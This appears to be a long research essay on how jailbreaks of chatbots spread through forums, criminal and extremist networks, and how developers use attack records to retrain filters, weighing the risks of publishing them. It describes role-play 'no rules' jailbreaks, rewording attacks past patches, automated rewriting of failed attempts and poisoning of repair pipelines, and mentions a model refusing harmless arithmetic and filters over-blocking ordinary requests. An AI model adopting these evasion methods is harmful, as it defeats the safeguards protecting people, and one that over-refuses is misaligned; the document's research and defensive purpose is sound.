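People post attacks on jailbreak forums so that others can use them, whereas the largest prize contests barred entrants from sharing attacks with one another during the contest. The companies whose models are being attacked can read the forum posts too. Forums are harder to study than games or contests because researchers can see what members posted, but not which posts members read or which attempts they kept to themselves.

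### A year of posts

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) made the first large measurement of jailbreak sharing in *Do Anything Now*. They collected 15,140 prompts that users had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, and counted 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The prompts came from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites that collect prompts, and two public datasets. The models under attack, mainly GPT-3.5, are long out of date, so the success rates are no guide to the models of 2026, though the way attacks spread may have changed less.

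Shen and colleagues counted a prompt as a jailbreak if it came from a forum or site devoted to jailbreaks, or if users elsewhere had labelled it as one. Three people then classified a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly, but Shen and colleagues don't report how often the users' labels were right.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) later checked the released data, which contained more entries than the original paper had counted. After they removed duplicates, 2,674 supposed jailbreaks remained, of which only about 900 were universal. They discarded 1,036 as role-play stories, mostly meant to draw explicit content from models with weak safeguards. Some of the discarded texts may still be jailbreaks that work for a single request, so fewer than two-thirds of the labels may have been wrong. But the original count of 1,405 probably includes many erotic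 stories as well as general-purpose attacks.

### Families of text

Shen and colleagues report 131 jailbreak "communities", which are groups of similar texts rather than groups of people. They compared every pair of jailbreaks by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. They linked two texts if their similarity was above 0.5, then used a standard algorithm to divide the network into clusters with many links inside them and few between them.

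This method separates jailbreaks that express the same idea in different words into different clusters, so there were probably far fewer than 131 ideas. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) sorted 448 jailbreaks from many of the same sites by idea and needed only ten patterns.

About nine in ten of the text families had fewer than nine texts. On average, two accounts posted each of these small families in two places over 42 days. For the 11 largest families, the averages were 24 accounts, seven places and 208 days.

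The families are good evidence of copying, because the average jailbreak had 555 tokens (roughly 400 words), and two people who independently had the same idea would be unlikely to write such similar texts at that length. The families are much weaker evidence of cumulative discovery, because nobody knows what the first person to post in each family had read.

Shen and colleagues suggest that people passed on the jailbreaks that worked, and their tests partly support this. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, jailbreaks from the 11 largest families succeeded 69% of the time on average, compared with 64% for a sample from the smaller ones. The difference was clearer in the share of tested jailbreaks that worked more than 95% of the time, which was 27% for large families and 12% for small ones. But some very effective jailbreaks hardly spread, perhaps because few people saw them.

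### How the attacks changed

In the earliest of the large jailbreak families, users asked the model to play a character with no rules. This family appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other forums about a month later. Another family soon followed, with prompts that combined several tactics and were more than twice as long.

Jailbreaks grew longer during the year. Their length peaked in June, September and November, when OpenAI released new versions of its models, so people may have been adding to old jailbreaks to get past new fixes. If so, the additions achieved little, because longer jailbreaks were only slightly more successful in the tests, and the difference could easily be due to chance. People who copy a jailbreak without knowing which parts matter have good reason to keep everything and add more.

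New families of jailbreak prompts usually started on Reddit or Discord and reached the prompt websites an average of 23 days later. One that started on Discord took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit. To avoid detection, members had asked one another not to post such prompts publicly. They evidently believed that developers read public forums and act on what they find.

Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied at least 62% of each month's jailbreaks. From September, websites supplied more than 75%. Shen and colleagues think users had begun to package jailbreaks with models as a ready-made service, and were using forums to promote them. But part of the apparent shift may reflect a growing taste for explicit role-play, which may have been labelled as jailbreaks. All the role-play stories that Piet and colleagues discarded by keyword came from FlowGPT, the largest source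 of jailbreaks among the websites.

Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 79% did so only once. But 28 accounts shared jailbreaks over more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most active account posted 36 over 250 days, joined discussions of strategy, and quickly adapted GPT-3.5 jailbreaks for GPT-4 and Google's Bard. If discovery on these forums was cumulative, persistent users like this one probably did much of it, though they may have built on their own work as much as on other people's.

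### How long a published jailbreak is useful

Five of the jailbreaks worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days. Because a jailbreak can stay online long after it stops working, Shen and colleagues also tested their collection on three versions of GPT-3.5. Their questions covered 13 topics that OpenAI's rules restricted, from malware to legal advice.

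| Success rate on GPT-3.5 | March 2023 | June 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 41% | 41% | 42% |
| Large families, average | 69% | 67% | 10% |
| Large families, best jailbreak | 100% | 100% | 48% |
| Smaller families, average | 64% | 61% | 16% |
| Smaller families, best jailbreak | 100% | 100% | 87% |

The success rate without a jailbreak is high because the model readily answered questions on topics such as political lobbying. The March version answered 5% of questions about illegal activity without a jailbreak, 52% with an average jailbreak from the large families, and 100% with the best jailbreak.

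Public jailbreaks were almost as effective in June as in March, though anyone at OpenAI could have read them. Then a single update stopped most of them from working. The November version refused even simple arithmetic when the prompt included one of the blocked jailbreaks, which suggests that a new safeguard was detecting the jailbreak text rather than assessing what the user was asking for.

The repair did not stop every variant. When Shen and colleagues used software to reword the jailbreaks, the average success rate rose from 10% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method. Three of the jailbreaks sampled from smaller families still worked more than 80% of the time without any rewording. Account owners' repairs in Tensor Trust also stopped exact copies of an attack much more reliably than similar attacks.

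Old techniques can also be useful against much newer models. FAR.AI reports that combinations of simple public techniques yielded many universal jailbreaks for two of four frontier models. Someone who has read about many techniques and can work out which ones to combine could gain a lot from this, though a person who only knows how to paste in an old text would probably gain little.

### Measuring change since then

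JailbreakChat, one of the websites that Shen and colleagues had searched, let members vote for prompts that worked and against those that didn't. Piet and colleagues recovered the votes for 76 universal jailbreaks between February and December 2023 from 188 archived copies of the site, and found that different jailbreaks dominated at different times.

They then simulated ten months of attacks. Each day they drew ten jailbreaks, choosing some because they were popular and others because their votes were rising fast. They also included the confirmed jailbreaks from the earlier dataset, along with ordinary requests to a chatbot. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

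A rise from 0.2% to 5.5% matters to a company with millions of users, but the detector still recognised about 19 in 20 of the later attacks. When Piet and colleagues retrained it every week on its own guesses instead of new human labels, it missed only 0.3% over the whole period. That could work only if most new jailbreaks closely resembled earlier ones. The forums seem to have produced a steady supply of variants but few new kinds of attack, as one would expect from the experiments on open sharing.

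The simulation is weaker evidence than a log of real attacks, because its rate of change depends partly on how Piet and colleagues assumed people choose jailbreaks. It also leaves out automated attacks and attacks that span several messages. The detector missed some automated attacks that looked nothing like its training data.

In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) studied what people typed to chatbots rather than what they posted on forums. They gathered 2.2 million conversations from six public datasets, including two from events at the DEF CON hacker convention, and analysed a sample of about 104,000. On 12 measures, such as length, range of vocabulary and predictability, jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations, and they did not become more complex over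 time. Creo and colleagues conclude that users are "stuck" at a certain level of complexity and that talk of an endless arms race is mistaken.

The study's definition of a jailbreak can't support such a broad conclusion. It counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if software rated both the user's words and the model's reply as toxic, and as a failed one if only the user's words were toxic. Swearing at a chatbot and getting sworn at in return therefore counts as a successful jailbreak, but politely talking it into explaining how to make a weapon may not. The study may mostly show that abusive conversations are about as complex as polite ones.

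This also helps to explain why Creo and colleagues found no growth in complexity, while Shen and colleagues found that jailbreaks were getting longer. People post jailbreaks on forums after finishing them and deciding they are worth sharing, and most people who are rude to a chatbot have never read one of these posts.

Creo and colleagues also warn that if ordinary users rarely invent sophisticated attacks, researchers who publish such attacks could give those users ones they would not have found alone. This is plausible, and it fits the idea that publication most helps people who can use a finding but couldn't make it. But Creo and colleagues did not test whether anyone in their data had used an attack from a research paper.

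None of these datasets covers the models or the forums of 2026. Measurements of the people who write jailbreaks are older still.

### How people learn

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025) interviewed 28 people for *Summon a demon and bind it* in December 2022 and January 2023, within two months of ChatGPT's release. They started with the most active people in online discussions and asked each to suggest others. The interviewees included researchers at Microsoft and Google, artists, students and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm.

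The interviewees described learning mainly by trial and error. A typical attack took them between 15 minutes and an afternoon. Several talked of magic or alchemy, and one said the techniques were less like tools than like powders and potions with unknown contents. They also learned from one another by posting odd results in group chats, where others would adopt the idea or change it. One interviewee compared this to improvised comedy.

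Defenders learned the same way. Professionals who tested models for companies relied on Twitter to build their own collections of techniques. One said their team had started with an academic framework but had to start over with language models, and did what Twitter users had been doing for months.

Most of the interviewees kept no orderly record of their prompts or the models' replies, though many thought they should. The community's knowledge was scattered across Twitter, Reddit, Discord, Slack and TikTok, often as screenshots, and a few people collected examples in blog posts. Blocked attempts are therefore missing from public records partly because people often didn't write them down.

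Forums preserve some information about failed jailbreaks in the responses to posts. Shen and colleagues found that the comments under a jailbreak often discussed whether it worked, and members of JailbreakChat could vote against one that didn't. Readers can learn from this that a jailbreak no longer works, but seldom why. Researchers may then lose even that information. Yu and colleagues, for example, left out any jailbreaks with negative votes when they collected their 448.

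Everyone Inie and colleagues interviewed shared work openly and described their intentions as harmless. Criminals may learn differently, and skilled attackers may post nothing and save their jailbreaks for later.

### Experts who imitate and novices who don't

Yu and colleagues tested whether people need any of this shared knowledge. They asked 92 people to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story and let them try as many times as they liked. Half rated themselves as novices at jailbreaking and half as experts. The researchers explained what a jailbreak was but gave no examples.

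Of the 46 novices, 39 began by simply asking for the story, and the model refused. Many later got around the refusal. The experts got more detailed answers and had more successful attempts, though Yu and colleagues don't give exact success rates for the two groups.

Yu and colleagues report that 41 of the experts imitated existing jailbreaks they had read, often down to the characters' names. (Their figure of 95.3% doesn't fit a group of 46.) The novices came up with some of the same strategies without intending to copy anything. Their attempts were more varied than the experts', and they invented a new kind of pretext that worked at least once for everyone who tried it. Yu and colleagues think the novices' ideas may have been more varied because they had seen fewer examples.

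This resembles the programming contest in which people who could read one another's code got better results from fewer approaches. But this study did not randomly assign people to know about jailbreaks. The experts rated their own expertise and may have differed from the novices in many other ways. The task, a fake news story, was also easy by current standards. Companies now guard other topics much more closely, and a modern system might have stopped every novice.

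Yu and colleagues also provide some of the most direct evidence of how useful failed attacks are to an attacker with software. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite 766 of their participants' failed attempts while another model scored the results. Within 100 rounds, 729 of the 766 had produced a fake news story. A program can use every entry in a list of failures as a starting point, whereas most people learn little from such a list, as the arrowhead experiments found.

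However, the failed attempts may not have contributed much. The program also borrowed sentences from existing jailbreaks, and Yu and colleagues did not test it without the failed attempts. But the 37 attempts it couldn't make work were all very short and simple, which suggests that the longer ones did contain something useful.

### Criminals, harassers and armed groups

For people who mean harm, the evidence that they share jailbreaks is much better than the evidence that they discover new ones.

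Shen and colleagues cite research that found jailbreak prompts in underground services that exploit public models. The operator of such a service can use one working jailbreak to serve all its customers, who don't need to know any themselves. The finding doesn't show whether operators write their own jailbreaks or take them from public forums.

In early 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across social media. Graphika, a company that studies online networks, traced them to the image board 4chan, where members had made a game of getting past the filters on image generators and shared their methods. They treated each new filter as another obstacle to beat. This looks more like cumulative discovery than copying, because a group that keeps getting past new filters must keep finding new wordings. It is unclear, though, how many members found new wordings and how many only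 used them.

Members of r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a Reddit forum, also traded tips on getting round image safeguards, according to WIRED's *Google’s and OpenAI’s Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis*. In one thread, a user posted a photograph of a woman in a sari and asked for a version showing her in a bikini, and another member made one. Reddit removed both posts after WIRED asked about them. Because the person who made the request didn't have to learn anything, counting only the people who have written or copied a jailbreak understates how many benefit from it.

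The best-documented case of organised teaching comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy held 57 interviews with 27 former members of the armed group Boko Haram. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes the study in detail. Former members said foreign operatives linked to Islamic State had come to their camps, handed out laptops and taught selected commanders to use chatbots and get past their safeguards. One session reportedly had 30 to 50 attendees. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that such training began in 2023.

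Both of Boko Haram's main factions set up specialist AI units. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools themselves, so they sent questions to the unit and got answers back. When a model refused a request, trained users could ask the foreign trainers for help, and when a company blocked an account, they switched to another. The trainers would therefore have heard about blocked attempts from several places, as forum readers do, but without leaving a public record for developers to find.

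All of this is evidence that people copied techniques, but it doesn't show where the trainers learned them. The trainers may have read public forums, worked the techniques out themselves or learned them from other armed groups. Juelich finds that knowledge of AI spread through the same networks that had long spread skills with weapons and drones.

The study is also limited by its reliance on former members' memories. It doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or test whether the same methods would work on current safeguards. HSToday dates the training sessions these members described to 2023–2025, so the evidence mostly concerns older models.

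Less organised extremists share material online. The broadcaster DW reported that researchers at Moonshot, which studies online extremism, saw people on Telegram exchanging prompts and links to chatbot conversations, and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. A linked conversation is a fuller record of an attack than most forum posts because it includes the model's replies. When a jailbreak takes many messages, sharing a link may be the only practical way to show someone else how the attempt went.

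### When a platform closes a forum

Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak on 18 December 2025. The forum had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it and more than 229,000 when it was banned (PiunikaWeb, 2025). Reddit's notice cited its rule against interfering with the normal use of the site. Around the same time, the social network X announced new terms, effective January 2026, that forbid jailbreaking and prompt injection meant to override safety controls.

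PiunikaWeb found members regrouping almost at once on Discord servers and moving their prompts to decentralised platforms, which no single company can shut down. URLert, a service that checks websites for threats, lists a jailbreak-sharing site under the forum's old name. The site runs on Lemmy, free software for hosting Reddit-style forums. It was online by February 2026 but had little traffic, and it may have no connection with the people who ran the original.

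These reports show that some sharing continued, but not how much. A useful study would count new jailbreaks and active accounts across several platforms before and after the ban, and test whether jailbreaks posted after the ban kept working for longer than earlier ones.

The 2023 data hint that jailbreaks may last longer when people share them in less public places. The family that took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit stayed out of general view for months, which would have given developers less chance to notice it. Of the three jailbreaks from smaller families that survived the November 2023 update, two came from Discord. That is too few to prove anything, especially since Discord supplied a third of all the jailbreaks in the collection.

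Discord servers are not very private. Shen and colleagues found the ones they studied through a public directory, and a developer's staff could do the same. The ban probably affected casual users more, since they might have come across a popular Reddit forum by accident but would have to look for an invitation to a server. The few people who post for months already use several platforms, and the most active account in the 2023 data was on three Discord servers.

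## What defenders gain from recorded attacks

Developers can read jailbreak forums too, but a record offers no protection until someone uses it to change a system. A Tensor Trust player could do this by rewriting a paragraph, while a company has to work out what an attack has in common with others and train a filter to recognise all of them without blocking ordinary customers.

### From a record to a repair

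Sangfor, a Chinese security company, sells a filter that checks what users send to chatbots and what the chatbots reply. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes, in unusual detail for a commercial product, how the company has updated the filter since April 2026.

Someone first has to notice the attack. Sangfor's staff collect new jailbreak techniques from customers' reports, their own tests, research papers and security forums. To find harmful topics that the filter doesn't cover, software also searches live traffic for conversations unlike anything in the filter's training data and groups those with similar meanings. It alerts staff only when a group reaches 30 conversations, so they don't have to review every unusual conversation, but they may miss harmful topics that rarely come up.

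Other automatic detectors have different blind spots. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that retrains itself on input that looks unfamiliar. When Ming and colleagues tested it on two kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language, it didn't flag either as unfamiliar, so it never learned to block them.

Once Sangfor's staff have confirmed a threat, they write a description of it and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then produce about 4,000 similar messages, half harmful and half harmless. When the threat is a new topic, the harmless messages are deliberately close to the harmful ones. For example, the models write requests for help with gambling and requests for material that discourages it. Other software checks the labels and sends bad examples back, and the company trains a new version of the filter on the rest.

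Between April and June 2026, this process dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language that the example-writing models handled badly, so the filter learned from poor examples. Staff took over after two failed rounds.

A filter can easily stop an attack by blocking everything that resembles it. Sangfor's original filter caught 97% of harmful role-play messages, but it also blocked 67% of harmless ones. Retraining cut the share of harmless messages blocked to 1.7% and left the share of harmful messages caught almost unchanged. The filter mostly learned which messages to allow, which it couldn't have learned from a list of attacks.

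The company also tests each new version against earlier threats before release. It accepts a drop of up to five points out of 100 on any one threat, so a fix can slightly weaken older protections.

A round of repair takes about 16 hours, or 24 if the filter needs a second stage of training. Staff used to spend 40 to 90 hours doing the same work by hand, and now spend about two hours. But these figures don't include the time an attack worked before anyone noticed it. Public posts may help defenders most by shortening that period, if someone at the company reads them.

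Attackers can also plant false records. *Rapid Poison* (2026) shows that these can corrupt a similar automated repair, making the new filter block legitimate requests. In one test, the filter refused 98% of harmless questions about law. This fell to 0% when a model hardened against manipulation wrote the training examples, though the researchers expect that other planted records could defeat any such model. Partly for this reason, Sangfor keeps a person in charge of confirming threats.

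Deploying a repair can also go wrong. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a test of Anthropic's filters in which one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The filter had caught the harmful answer, but a programming error let some more of the text through before the system stopped.

### What a filter can learn from a few examples

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how well a few recorded attacks protect against others of the same kind. They gave each defence one successful example of each of six published kinds of jailbreak. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per kind. The researchers tested the repaired systems on new attacks of the same kinds and on altered versions that the defences hadn't seen.

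The best of five methods retrained a small filter that reads the user's message before the main model. Averaged over GPT-4o and two open-weight models, it cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold for the original kinds of attack and more than 15-fold for altered versions. Another method, which had a language model write text-matching rules, also worked well against the original kinds but lost much more of its effect against the altered ones.

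Much of the filter's protection came from the imitations. When it trained only on the observed examples, attacks succeeded 12% of the time across both tests. When it also trained on 1,000 imitations of each example, they succeeded about 1.3% of the time. A defender who has one good example and a capable language model may therefore gain little from an archive of a hundred variants, but the first record of a new technique is much more valuable.

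These 2024 results come from a test that was easier than real conditions in several ways. Peng and colleagues chose the altered versions in advance, so nobody was trying to beat the repaired filter. The filter refused only slightly more harmless messages than before, but they measured this on the same public collection of chats that had supplied its harmless training examples. They also assumed that the company could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. They warn that fast repair suits misuse that takes many exchanges, and may come too late if a single answer can cause serious harm.

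Later work supports the main finding. In *AdaptiveGuard*, existing filters stopped as few as 12% of some jailbreaks that were missing from their training data, while the new filter stopped all of them after a median of two updates. It then scored 85 out of 100 on older material, so the updates may have made it worse at handling that material. Sangfor's filter also improved on three published attacks that weren't in its training data, although they used techniques it had been trained on. Its scores rose from 71–82 to 92–97.

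### How quickly a filter goes out of date

Piet and colleagues found that weekly retraining kept a jailbreak detector from going out of date, and they also tested how much human labelling this takes. The table shows the share of jailbreaks each detector missed over the whole period, with 0.3% of harmless messages wrongly flagged.

| How the detector learned | Started with a month of labelled data | Started with a week |
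|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 3.1% | 4.5% |
| Retrained weekly on labels from people | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Retrained weekly on its own guesses | 0.2% | 2.7% |

With a month of labelled data to start from, the detector could label all later data as well as people could. With only a week, it mislabelled more data and then trained on those mistakes. When it also retrained monthly instead of weekly, it missed 4.4% of attacks, hardly better than never retraining. A good initial set of labelled attacks therefore saves a lot of later work, and a small developer may have only public records to build one from.

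Retraining on guesses works only while new attacks resemble old ones. For attacks that don't, Piet and colleagues built a separate monitor that ignores the wording. When a model gives a harmful answer, the monitor extracts the suspected jailbreak from the user's message and tests it with ten other harmful requests. If the jailbreak gets harmful answers of several kinds, the monitor reports it. The monitor caught 51% and 79% of the successful attacks from two automated search methods, while the retrained detector caught 10% and 14%. The monitor needs the model's replies as well as the users' messages, so a company can run it on live traffic but a reader of forum posts can't.

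### Filters trained on generated attacks

Anthropic's classifiers depend less on recorded attacks. Sharma and colleagues started with written rules about what the classifiers should allow and block, and had a language model write harmful and harmless conversations to match. They also gave a model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and asked it to invent new attacks. Since descriptions were enough, a public record that explains a technique but leaves out the text of the attack can still help a defender.

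In automated tests on jailbreaks that the classifiers hadn't trained on, the protected model refused over 95%, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of real users' traffic and required 24% more computing. Sharma and colleagues also paid people to attack an earlier version for an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. But that version refused far more harmless requests, so its result doesn't show that the more practical version would hold up as well.

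*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers found 13 serious flaws in 695,000 attempts on the earlier design. Four of these could get answers to every target question. Many of the attacks exploited the fact that one classifier read only the user's message and another read only the answer. Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the message and answer together, and testers found two serious flaws in 226,000 attempts. That is about half the earlier rate, but with so few flaws, the difference could easily be due to chance.

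The final design combines this classifier with a low-compute detector based on the model's internal activity. It flagged about 500 of every million messages in real traffic, compared with about 3,800 refused by the 2025 version. In 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. People outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, but this took considerable effort and automated tools.

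The flaws that testers reported led Anthropic to change the structure of its safeguard, a clear case of defenders learning from attack records. The change made the two classifiers less separate, which a longer list of blocked texts would not have done. The records came from paid, private testing.

Other researchers have also automated the attacker. *DARWIN* (2026) describes a filter that trains continuously on new jailbreaks developed by a program. The filter caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe messages across nine benchmarks, but this figure doesn't measure how many harmless messages it blocked.

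### Why old attacks make poor tests

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that 12 published defences all failed against attackers who adapted to them, although most had almost no reported successful attacks in their original tests.

A defense's score on a fixed set of attacks can overstate how well it will stop a real attacker. A filter that blocks 99 of 100 recorded attacks scores 99%, but an attacker who can try all 100 will get through. Attackers can also write new attacks after seeing which ones fail. Public sets contain attacks that worked on earlier models, and developers have had time to train against them, so a good score may show only that a developer did so.

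*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten downloadable filters on public test messages and on 145 newly written ones. All ten did worse on the new messages. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, which had the best overall score, classified 91% of the public messages correctly but only 34% of the new ones. The accuracy of one IBM filter fell by only 6.5 percentage points.

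Young suspects that the filters were trained on the public messages, but the comparison can't show this. The new messages were often subtler, with harmful requests framed as business or research, and almost all of them called for a refusal. The public set included hundreds of harmless conversations, which a permissive filter gets right even if it can't detect attacks.

Sangfor's results show that a company testing only on published attacks can overestimate or underestimate how well a model handles live ones. Qwen3Guard-8B scored 97 out of 100 on a published role-play attack and 86 on role-play attacks from Sangfor's live traffic. For another technique, it scored 61 on the published attack and 93 on live traffic.

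The industry group MLCommons keeps its test attacks secret so that developers can't train on them. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) argue that training on public test prompts can raise a model's score without making it any safer. MLCommons publishes its methods and overall results, but only approved auditors and researchers can see the attacks themselves. As a result, most outsiders can't check the results or use the attacks to improve a filter.

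The benchmark uses known techniques, and developers may have already trained against many of them. Three of its eight models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers to requests wrapped in a jailbreak than to the same requests in plain words. They may have recognised the jailbreak's form, as GPT-3.5 apparently did after its November 2023 update, and refused regardless of what was asked. They may also have failed to understand some of the disguised requests. The results are also uncertain because the software that judged the answers wrongly marked 38% of safe answers as unsafe.

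Defenders can still use old attacks to test whether a system meets a minimum standard, though passing shows nothing more than that. Failing is good evidence that the system is weak, since anyone can find these attacks.

### Private logs and public records

A company that runs its own model can get most of these benefits from private records. Its logs contain every message and reply, including those from failed attacks, and the account that sent each message. The company can also test a repair on real customers' traffic without affecting them, which is how Anthropic measured its 0.05%. Privacy rules kept Piet and colleagues from using a provider's logs, so they had to simulate their traffic.

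Such a company can still learn from public records about attacks that nobody has yet tried on its own model. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran more than 10,000 jailbreak prompts on each of 20 open-weight models. They found that a strong attack on one model was more likely to work on another if the two represented ordinary text in similar ways. An attack on a similar model is therefore a useful warning. Companies can agree to share some of these warnings privately, but only members of the agreement receive them.

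Outside researchers depend on public records much more. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes a search for jailbreak tactics in two large public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The researchers had GPT-4 pick out the tactics, then grouped them by theme and used them in safety training. *JailbreakHunter* (2024) describes software that groups conversations so that people can look for attacks in them. Every expert who tried it found jailbreaks, and one found clusters of successful attacks that looked different from previously reported ones. Logs like these can reveal attacks that users never posted on a forum.

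Public collections also supply the training and test data for many research filters. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes a filter trained on one public set, WildGuardMix, and tested on another, WildJailbreak. Even Sangfor, which has its own customers' traffic, added examples from public benchmarks to its filter's original training data.

A small developer may have too few users to see an attack before it does damage, and no staff to study it afterwards. Its practical choice is often a ready-made filter, which is limited by the attack records its makers could get. Closing public archives would therefore hurt small developers more than OpenAI or Anthropic. It would also make large companies' claims about their safeguards harder for outsiders to check. According to the critique of jailbreak papers in ICLR Blogposts, systems have become harder to break,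 but much of the progress comes from closed products with many hidden parts, which outsiders find hard to evaluate.

These groups don't all need the same kind of record. A researcher who wants to know which tactics are common can work from descriptions and counts, while a developer training a filter needs examples. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that one or a few examples of each technique would give the developer much of the benefit.

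### Hosted models and downloaded copies

When a company hosts a model, one repair protects all its users at once. A separate filter makes repairs faster, because the company can retrain a small filter in hours without changing the large model. After the repair, a public record of the attack is of little use against that service, unless the repair missed some variants.

A downloaded copy has no such protection unless the person running it adds some. A business can put a filter in front of an old model to help stop customers from misusing its chatbot or outsiders from hijacking it. But someone who runs a copy at home and wants harmful answers can remove the filter. Downloaded filters also go out of date, like Piet and colleagues' fixed detector, unless their operators replace them.

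Small models that people can run on modest hardware may need the most help against known attacks. In the MLCommons test, known jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe answers by about 21 percentage points in the three smallest models, compared with less than 8 points across all eight models. Three models are too few to confirm this, but if the pattern holds, old public attacks are still most useful against small models, whose operators are the least likely to have a security team.

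When an attack is published, the host of a closed model can fix it. Operators of downloaded models may have no other way to learn about the attack, but their copies are still exposed when everyone else learns about it too. Maple and colleagues count the lack of a central fix as a reason for more caution with open-weight models. If a downloadable filter were released with a description of the technique, operators could install it before the full text became public.

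### Whether to publish blocked attempts

Records of blocked attempts are the hardest to justify publishing on defensive grounds. They show a defender what the system already stops, and the company that blocked the attempts has usually logged them itself. Piet and colleagues designed their monitor to skip attempts that produced no harmful answer. They argue that missing these does little harm if the model already resists them, and that if an effective attack fails once, the monitor will probably catch it when somebody uses it again.

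Records of failed attacks help defenders measure how often attacks succeed, since a success rate cannot be calculated from successes alone. They also show which techniques people are trying, so defenders can prepare before one works. After an update, developers can rerun the blocked attempts to check whether the new version has lost a protection that the old one had.

A single refusal is weak evidence that a defence works. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test in which researchers repeatedly sent identical harmful requests. The success rate reached 100% when they counted any reply without the usual refusal phrases as a success, and 50% when a language model judged the content of the replies. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra successes came from safeguards that work only some of the time or from incoherent replies that fooled the judge. Either way, a log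 entry marked "blocked" is much more informative if it also gives the number of tries, the model version and how the answer was judged.

Defenders can get most of these benefits from tables of techniques, attempts and outcomes, without the attack texts. An attacker with software could use the texts themselves, as Yu and colleagues' experiment with rewriting failed attempts suggested. Publishing the text of every failed attempt to get dangerous information from a current model seems to help defenders too little to justify that risk.

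The case is stronger for a contest such as LLMail-Inject, where the attacks had a harmless goal and the records show how far each one got. Researchers can see from these records which layer of a defence stopped a failed attack and which layers it had already passed.

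## Field data on software vulnerabilities before and after disclosure

Researchers have studied how attacks on thousands of real organisations and computers changed when someone published a flaw in ordinary software. The evidence on AI so far includes nothing similar. Many of the software studies are more than ten years old, and none randomly assigned flaws to be published or kept secret, but they still offer some of the best field evidence on how attackers and defenders respond to the same information.

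### Full disclosure at 960 firms

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compares flaws disclosed directly to the public with flaws that the finder first reported privately. It uses 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems, which watch a network's traffic for signs of attack, at 960 firms. According to Siddharth Bhattacharya's summary, the firms were clients of one security provider and the alerts came from 2006 and 2007. Details of each flaw came from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public catalogue.

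After full disclosure, attacks spread faster from firm to firm and reached more firms. On any given day, a firm that had not yet been attacked was also more likely to face its first attack. The total number of attacks was about the same, but they started and ended earlier.

If the same number of attacks reached more firms, each firm must have received fewer on average. The difference in the number of firms attacked may have been small. Ransbotham and Mitra's *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2013), an earlier analysis of 960 firms, reports that full disclosure slightly increased the number of firms attacked and slightly reduced the total number of attacks.

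Mitra and Ransbotham, in LSE Business Review, attribute the early end of the attacks to faster countermeasures. Attackers drop an attack when it stops working, so an earlier end probably means that defenders acted sooner.

A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose that each day attackers reach 1% of the firms that are still unprotected, and another 4% of those firms install a countermeasure. Attackers reach one firm in five before it installs the countermeasure, and the average firm is either attacked or protected after 20 days. If full disclosure doubles both rates, attackers still reach one firm in five, but the average time falls to ten days. If it triples the attackers' rate and only doubles the defenders', attackers reach 27% of firms. Mitra and Ransbotham's results look like a mild version of the last case.

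The evidence that defenders sped up is indirect. Attackers might also abandon a flaw because they have already hit the targets they wanted. But according to notes on the blog rud.is from a 2011 talk about the research, vendors patched flaws faster when the flaws were disclosed immediately. This gives some support to the explanation that attackers abandon flaws because of countermeasures.

A later study by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, covering 473 flaws that attackers had exploited, suggests the opposite. According to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, it found that publishing exploit code before a patch existed gave criminals a head start and did not make companies more urgent about fixing the problem. Both findings may be right. The firms in Mitra and Ransbotham's study paid a specialist to watch their networks, and a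 specialist can add a rule that blocks an attack before any patch exists. A company without a specialist may have to wait for the patch.

The same number of attacks can cause different amounts of harm, because an alert records an attempt whether or not it succeeds. Earlier attempts reach more systems that are still unprotected, so an equal number of attempts could cause more break-ins after full disclosure.

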